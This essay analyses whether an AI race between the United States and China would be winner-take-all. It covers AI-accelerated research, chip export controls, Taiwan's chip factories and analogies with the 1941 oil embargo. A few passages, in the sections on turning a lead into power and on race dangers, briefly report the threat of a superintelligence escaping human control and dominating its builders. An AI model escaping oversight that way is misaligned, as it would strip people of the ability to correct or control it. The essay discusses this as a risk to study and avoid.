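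In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome that deterrent and do what it liked with them. They compare sole possession of superintelligence with the advantage the Spanish conquistadors had over the Aztecs. But they doubt that anyone could achieve it unopposed, because rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the attempt.

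### What American and Chinese leaders have said

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. The next day, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He answered that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the technology's risks.

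Trump said much the same about superintelligence at the United Nations, as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports. At a White House event that month, he said the race could have only a winner and a loser, with no second place. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) notes that he did not say when the race would end or on what terms. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, was clearer about what the winner would gain. He says in National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* that the leading country in AI will become the pre-eminent military power.

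The idea predates this administration's use of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

At a conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese President Xi Jinping, by contrast, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which eventually spread to many countries (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He called for open-source development and sharing and, according to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), opposed putting one country's security above that of others. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* reports his warning that a concentration of computing power and expertise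 could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In that warning, he assumes that advantages in AI build up, but not that one country will end up with all of them.

Xi was addressing foreign governments whose support China wants, and China has good reason to favour sharing because its access to the best chips is limited. He sounded more competitive when he spoke to his own ministers in January. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that he called AI "epoch-making" and wanted a "whole-of-nation" effort to overcome technical bottlenecks. He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which suggests he does not think a few months could decide everything. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

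### Does AI speed up AI research?

The winner-take-all claim holds only if AI speeds up AI research, the leader pulls further ahead as a result, the lead turns into economic or military power, and rivals fail to copy, steal or retaliate in time. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 24 per cent chance. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and someone who expects AI to speed up research explosively would give the later steps higher odds.

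There is good evidence that the first step has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

AI can speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose better AI makes research 10 per cent faster, and the extra research improves AI enough to add another 8 percentage points, then 6.4, and so on. Each gain is four fifths of the one before, so the total speed-up levels off at 50 per cent. If each gain were larger than the last, research would keep accelerating until something else ran short, such as chips or electricity. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough"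 for self-sustaining acceleration, though they are getting stronger.

Many researchers think much faster progress is possible later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years. These were guesses about conditions nobody had experienced, so they show that experts take the idea seriously but are weak evidence that it is true.

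### Does the leader pull further ahead?

Faster research helps the leader only if its rivals cannot speed up as much. But even if a follower stays the same number of months behind, faster progress can widen the gap in capability. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year, and a follower is six months behind. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable. If capability began to double every month and the follower were still six months behind, the leader's systems would be 64 times as capable. If the follower could cut its delay to one month, the leader's advantage would fall to a factor of two.

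So far, rivals have usually stayed close to the leader. Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Aschenbrenner himself writes that it was competing seriously a year and a half later. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to those of OpenAI and Meta, and TechRadar reported that it needed about one eleventh of the computing power. In early 2026, *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, said that only a few countries produced the most advanced models but that many groups were not far behind.

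Pruet and colleagues also describe two patterns that favour the leader. The groups that spent the most on computing have been the first to reach important levels of capability. Models also tend to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one important threshold first may reach many of them first. Better models also attract investment, which pays for more chips. These patterns could keep the same few companies or countries in front for years, but their lead might not grow.

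### Turning a lead into power

A country must put better AI to use before it gains power from it. Many of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought the hardest part would be getting armed forces and other institutions to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared these institutions to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, which could in one day produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. They think that either AI is not yet capable enough or people have not found out how to turn that much output into a fundamental change in national power.

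They also give an example of how quickly this could change. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. Navies might then find submarines that their owners had expected to keep hidden for decades. Several countries rely on submarines to protect their nuclear deterrent, so a lead in research could upset the military balance before anyone had built a robot army.

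The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical of such claims. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and a military that knows how to use it. Each involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and different information. AI might give them better advice, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

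His main argument is that even enormous economic growth would not let an AI leader safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To disarm a rival first, the leader would have to find and destroy almost every weapon in an attack it could never test under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities.

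Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome such defences. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon objects that if people may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, they can invent threats no policy could meet, though he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

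Fearon has the better argument about present-day planning, because a government cannot sensibly stake its survival on disarming a rival with inventions that do not yet exist. But he mainly discusses countries with nuclear weapons, which most countries lack. His argument also does not rule out lasting economic dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, since a company could run more AI workers by buying more chips. A country with the best models and the most chips could then become far richer than the others without conquering anyone.

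The claim also assumes that the winner would control its own AI. Rendall and colleagues regard losing that control as the most important new danger in the race. A superintelligence that escaped human control could dominate the country that built it as well as that country's rivals.

### Copying, theft and retaliation

Aschenbrenner gives some of the best reasons to think a lead would not last. In 2024 he wrote that China could already make fairly advanced chips, and that a Huawei chip was only two to three times worse value than its Nvidia equivalent. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States' total. He thought American companies might have better algorithms, but that China could easily steal them because the companies' security was so poor. China might also steal a finished model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and use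 the model to start its own cycle of AI-driven research.

He offered this as an argument for better security, which a government might manage to provide. But secrecy would not stop others from making the same discoveries. Pruet and colleagues mention that a British intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it hidden for years before it appeared in the open literature. They suggest that AI could make scientific and technical secrets harder to keep, because a good enough system could work them out without stealing anything.

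Rivals could also attack the leader's AI project, either by interfering with the training of a model through a cyberattack or by bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They argue that this threat already exists and that it should deter any country from trying to dominate the others.

Whether a country would carry out the threat depends partly on how suddenly the benefits of AI arrive. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one of them permanently behind. If AI improves gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the weaker country has a stronger incentive to attack first. The leading country is therefore in most danger when winning would be worth most. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, argues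 that a false belief in such a sudden advantage could have the same effect, because national leaders would act on what they expected a rival's AI to do.

But sabotage is an uncertain safeguard. A rival has to know what is happening, and Pruet and colleagues think an important discovery in a small data centre might be impossible to see from outside. Bombing a data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. Countries have so far responded in less dangerous ways. Moskovsky Komsomolets reports that China reacted to American restrictions on advanced chips by speeding up its own designs, and that in 2025 it limited exports of rare-earth metals needed to make chips.

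### Could a threshold make past catch-up irrelevant?

People who believe in a decisive lead can reasonably argue that all the evidence of rivals catching up comes from a period when humans did most of the research. If AI took over all of the research, the first laboratory to reach that point might make years of progress before the next one got there. Pruet and colleagues agree that past trends in AI are often unreliable predictors, and they treat a sudden jump in capability as a serious possibility.

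They also explain how steady progress in AI could produce a sudden advantage. In a complicated military operation, a move may look attractive until someone works out its consequences many steps later. For example, a system that can plan ten steps ahead will avoid a trap that becomes visible only at the tenth step, which a system planning nine steps ahead would fall into. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a large difference to the result in some situations.

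The reply is a good reason not to assume that followers will always catch up, but it is much weaker evidence that a decisive threshold exists. Past catch-up is a poor guide because no one has experience of what lies beyond such a threshold, and that also makes it hard to predict what would happen there. The leader would also need time to use its advantage. If it needed a year to build new weapons and its rival was six months behind, the rival would cross the threshold halfway through that year.

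Aschenbrenner answers that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, for instance by hacking into enemy forces and shutting them down. This would avoid the delay of building factories, but the claim then depends on whether software alone could quickly disarm a nuclear power. Fearon expects such a country to protect itself by cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks.

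The amount of computing power needed to reach the threshold would also affect how much warning rivals had. If it were far more than anyone had yet used, perhaps only the United States and China could afford it, but each could roughly estimate when the other would get there. If a new algorithm and a modest data centre were enough, the leader might surprise everyone, although many other groups could then afford to follow. Secrecy would matter most in this second case, because the leader would have to keep the algorithm to itself long enough to turn it into power.

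## How far the interwar record applies to AI

A country that is behind in AI can try to build what the leader has, seize or steal it, or stop the leader from getting more. German and Japanese planners faced similar choices over oil and ore, so the four questions asked about their conquests also apply to AI: what a state hopes to gain, what it would actually gain, what else could supply the same thing, and how others would react.

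No state has yet captured a leading chip factory, so nobody can measure a transfer discount for AI as Liberman did for occupied Europe. The grades in the table are inferences from how each asset works.

| Asset | Prize for a rival | Transfer discount | Alternative supply | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chip factories | Control of the most advanced chips | Very high if foreign suppliers leave, low if they stay | Imports, or a domestic industry | Possible war, loss of suppliers |
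| Computing centres | Power to train and run models | Low if captured intact, but hardly anyone could capture them | Buying chips or renting computing time | Retaliation, perhaps by a nuclear power |
| Model weights | A leading model without the research | Low at first, rising within months | Open models, or imitation of a model's answers | Tighter security |
| Skilled staff | Know-how that nobody has written down | Low for willing recruits, very high for captives | Training | Higher pay, limits on travel |
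| Critical minerals | Inputs for chips, and a hold over buyers | Low at the mine | Stockpiles, new mines and refineries | Counter-controls, a search for other sellers |

### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Most belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that these factories are a very different prize from the Dutch East Indies' oilfields, though the two may look alike. An oilfield produces oil for whoever holds it, whereas TSMC's best production lines need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML in turn depends on German lasers and optics. The factories also need specialty chemicals from Japan, and chip designers rely mostly on American software.

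ASML and TSMC have reportedly arranged to disable TSMC's extreme ultraviolet machines remotely if an invader takes them. Pham and Scholten conclude that China would capture factories that produce nothing, which would mean a transfer discount of almost 100 per cent. Factories in occupied France had a milder form of this problem when they ran short of coal. Germany could have sent them more coal, but China might be unable to replace the disabled machines soon, since Pham and Scholten cite estimates that it will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030.

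The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is less confident that the suppliers would leave. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he describes how China might gain control of Taiwan without invading, for instance by claiming the right to collect customs duties on its imports. He doubts that the United States would let anyone destroy factories it relies on, or that a Dutch company would enforce American sanctions while transatlantic relations are so poor. If he is right, China could take over a working industry, much as Germany took over the Czech tank factories.

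His doubt is more convincing about destroying the factories than about withdrawing support from them. Once China decided who received the chips, the United States would have much less reason to keep the factories running. The size of the discount would then depend on decisions in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and Chinese planners could not be sure beforehand what those decisions would be.

China might still want to deny the chips to the United States. On Pham and Scholten's figures, which are uncertain, the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. If the United States could get no new chips, and China added a third of its present computing power every year (5 per cent of the present world total), China would need almost 12 years to catch up. Old American chips would wear out in that time, but new factories in the United States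 would make replacements for some of them. Denial would therefore hurt the United States badly, but China would take years to get ahead.

### Computing centres, weights and staff

A conqueror could use a captured computing centre as long as it had electricity and someone to run it. But the largest American centres are inside a nuclear-armed country, so a rival could attack them far more easily than it could occupy them. Captured chips would also be a one-time gain, like the metal that Germany looted from France, because the new owner would have to keep replacing them to stay competitive.

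Unlike a captured chip factory, stolen model weights would be usable at once, and the thief would have no population to police. The owner would keep its copy, so it would lose its lead over the thief but not the model. Stealing weights therefore does less direct damage to a rival than seizing an oilfield does.

The gain from stealing a model would be limited by how many chips the thief had. If China and the United States used all their high-end computing power to run the same model, China could run only about a fifth as many copies. The stolen model would also soon be out of date. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match its model Mythos, whose uses include finding software flaws, within six to 18 months. He thinks OpenAI may have done so already. A theft therefore saves the thief some months of research, after which it has to make its own progress or steal again. The gain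 might last longer if the stolen model could do much of that research itself.

Rivals can also copy a model by milder means, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this illicitly. Secrecy would probably slow such copying more than stop it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that even equally strict security would leave rival AI teams close behind.

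Ferguson puts the number of top AI engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. A company can hire such people, but a government would gain little by capturing them, because their work is hard to supervise and easy to do badly. Germany's labour draft in Western Europe also drove many of the workers it wanted into hiding. Taiwan's factories would likewise be hard to run if their engineers fled or stopped cooperating, even if every foreign supplier stayed.

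### Critical minerals

Minerals are the AI asset most like the raw materials of the 1930s. A mine needs fewer skilled workers than a chip factory, and an occupier could fence it off. Ferguson says China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals used in some kinds of chip. China does not need to conquer a supply of these metals, and its rivals cannot realistically take China's by force.

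China has instead used its position to pressure buyers. Pham and Scholten describe its export controls on rare-earth metals as mostly a reaction to foreign measures. In 2025, however, China extended the controls to trade outside its borders. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, calls that expansion "tit-for-tat" in a column reposted by WWSG.

This power is real but likely to weaken if China uses it often. Buyers can open mines and refineries elsewhere, though these take years to build. Chipmakers also need so little gallium and germanium that storing several years' supply would be far easier than storing oil was for Japan in 1941.

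### The comparison with the oil embargo of 1941

The closest published comparison with the 1930s is about cutting off a country's supplies rather than conquest. Mulder told ChinaTalk that American, Dutch, Japanese and British chip restrictions now surround China much as an American, British and Dutch oil embargo once surrounded Japan. The countries involved are the same, except that Japan and China have switched sides. He added, "I'm not saying we're in the same situation yet."

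Others have made similar comparisons. In a 2020 National Interest article, *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?*, the political scientist Graham Allison asked whether an American ban on chip sales to Huawei could become another August 1941, when the United States cut off oil to Japan. In 2023 Fortune quoted the investor Ray Dalio as saying, "Chips is like oil back then."

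A chip embargo is probably less dangerous than the oil embargo on Japan was. Japan's navy would have run out of oil within about two years, whereas China can keep using the chips it has. In an interview posted by Tufts University, Miller compares a military's use of chips to that of a new car, which may contain a thousand chips, most of them very simple. China can make simple chips itself. It also has a much larger domestic economy than Japan had, as 19FortyFive points out. Japan could hope to replace American oil by seizing Sumatra, but no territory near China would give it a complete chip industry.

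Mulder's account of Spain shows why this last difference matters. In the summer of 1940 the United States and Britain withheld oil from Spain for a few weeks to discourage its dictator, Francisco Franco, from joining the Axis. Six tankers a month could supply the whole country, so stopping two in Houston was warning enough. Franco had just come out of a civil war, and Hitler had no oil to spare for him. Mulder thinks this success made American officials too confident when they cut off Japan a year later. Unlike Spain, Japan had another source of oil it could try to seize, in the Dutch East Indies.

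China today does not closely resemble either country. It is far stronger than Spain was, and it cannot solve its problem by conquest as easily as Japan hoped to. But it can build its own industry, so an embargo seems more likely to push it towards self-sufficiency than immediate war.

### Do chip controls slow China or speed it up?

The United States imposed its main chip export controls in October 2022. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials wanted to cut China off from the advanced chips used in its military modernization, surveillance and wider economy. The rules also covered American-made chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world. The government expanded them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions under American pressure.

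The embargoes against Japan tightened steadily until 1941, but the controls on China have recently loosened. Pham and Scholten report that the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, case by case, and it has since cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. It has also taken a share of the revenue from some chip sales instead of blocking them.

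China has made chips and AI central to its 15th Five-Year Plan. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown quickly, although the chips are less advanced than the best foreign ones. Chinese work on extreme ultraviolet machines still has serious problems with reliability and making enough usable chips.

Pham and Scholten think broad controls are self-defeating. Each restriction gives China a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers, and once it has replaced them, it will have less to lose by attacking Taiwan. They object similarly to American plans to make more chips at home, since the United States may be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories if it no longer needs them. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and state in advance how China could get the controls lifted.

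*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is also sceptical, for a different reason. It examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and gave members reasons to break the rules. The Soviet Union still obtained important technologies, and the paper finds the present controls similarly porous.

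Miller disagrees that the controls created China's ambition. In the Tufts interview, he argues that China would have kept progressing if the United States had done nothing. He also sees little value in holding controls back as a threat, because the threat of sanctions did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine. Other supporters of controls want to prolong China's dependence. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) considers restricting tools and components for less advanced chips as well as the most advanced ones, so that China must keep importing finished chips. He accepts that this could be costly for the United States and its partners.

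Controls can slow China now and speed it up later. In an invented example, China would have made its own advanced chipmaking machines in 2038 without controls, but its effort to escape them brings this forward to 2032. China would have fewer good chips until 2032 and more independence afterwards. Someone who expects AI to become decisive before 2030 would favour the controls, while someone who expects a long rivalry would be more doubtful. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their argument assumes the risk of war over Taiwan is spread over many years.

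The 2026 figures do not settle the dispute. The United States' large lead in computing power could mean that the controls work, but the United States was ahead before 2022 and has spent more. Huawei's growth could mean that the controls sped up China's switch to domestic chips, but China was already supporting its chip industry. It is similarly hard to tell how much the sanctions on Italy encouraged Germany to become self-sufficient, because Germany had wanted this for years.

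The record gives clearer grounds to worry about export controls that keep changing. By alternately banning and permitting chip sales, the United States may give China a lasting reason to become independent while withholding few chips. Its partial trade restrictions on Japan before 1941 had much the same effect.

### Why a race could be dangerous on its own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for racing to superintelligence by accepting its premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would then see the leading country's project as a threat to its own survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited.

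On these assumptions, a country could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project or thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think the first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments are informed, and that the project would probably be too large to keep secret. If rivals stay close enough to think they can win, the leader cannot count on winning.

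A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own superintelligence, and rushing to build it before rivals did would make that more likely. If the country kept control, the small group in charge of the system could become more powerful than the courts and elected government.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 6, a two-sided race 3, and holding back while the other races 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 43 per cent likely to do the same. If a two-sided race is worth only 1, because war is more likely, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025),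 a short version of the argument, says for this reason that inspections need not be perfect.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the leader could safely control superintelligence and disarm its rivals will choose a number like 12. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect an overwhelming advantage but ignore how a rival would react to that prospect.

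Real governments may also be less alert than the argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. But they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Ferguson thinks China already has reason to act early. In a 2023 Hoover Institution interview, he said China could not wait indefinitely over Taiwan, because each year gave the United States more time to prepare the island's defences. His 2026 paper adds a second reason, China's fear of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Hitler in 1939 and Nagano in 1941 also reasoned that delay would weaken their position. Ferguson, however, compares the present with the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 and the Cuban missile crisis, so the link to the 1930s is an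 inference from his argument.

### Where the comparison fails

Countries have mostly built their leads in AI by investing at home, so the difficulty of policing a conquered population tells us little about whether such a lead will last. The growth of the American economy during the Second World War is a better guide, since it was probably worth more than all the Axis conquests together. A country that builds its strength at home may still alarm others, as the controls on China show, but it gives them less obvious cause to form an alliance than an invader does.

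AI also differs from territory and oil because software can be copied. Two countries can use the same model at once, which makes AI easier to spread and harder to monopolize.

AI may also be more cumulative than anything Germany or Japan seized, because a good enough model can help design a better one, while an ore field could not improve its own extraction. Steelworks could supply steel for more steelworks, as planners in Manchuria hoped, but each took years to build and needed more ore, coal and workers. If AI research came to need much less human labour, the failures of the 1930s would be poor evidence against rapid growth.

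Nuclear weapons also limit conquest in a way nothing did in 1939, so China and the United States are unlikely to try to seize each other's AI assets by force.

Germany and Japan were both defeated, so these two cases also cannot show how often expansion succeeds. A study of the United States' expansion across North America would give a much more favourable view of conquest, because the settlers faced no coalition like the one that defeated Germany and Japan, and the country kept the land.

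An analogy can be useful even when the cases differ this much. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that many use the comparison as a source of concepts or a warning against failed policies. Planners can use the interwar cases in the same way, as a reason to ask whether a captured factory would work and who would join the other side, but they cannot use them to estimate the odds that one country will dominate AI.

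### The risk of underrating a resource

Governments can also lose by underestimating how cumulative a resource is. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave up the fortifications that protected Czechoslovakia's arms industry. They had other reasons to avoid war that year, but the factories they left exposed later supplied tanks for the invasion of France.

A government could make a similar mistake with AI if it assumed that a small lead would always disappear. For example, if the United States sells H200 chips to China and they help Chinese companies build models that speed up their research, China may gain far more than the United States earns from the sale. But if Chinese factories will soon make chips that are nearly as good, refusing to sell would cost American companies revenue and give Huawei more customers.

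Better protection for model weights is easier to justify because it would help in both situations. It would preserve a lead if the lead turned out to matter, and it would threaten other countries less than attacking their data centres would. It could still conflict with the inspections Katzke and Futerman want, since a laboratory that hides its work from spies may also be harder to inspect.
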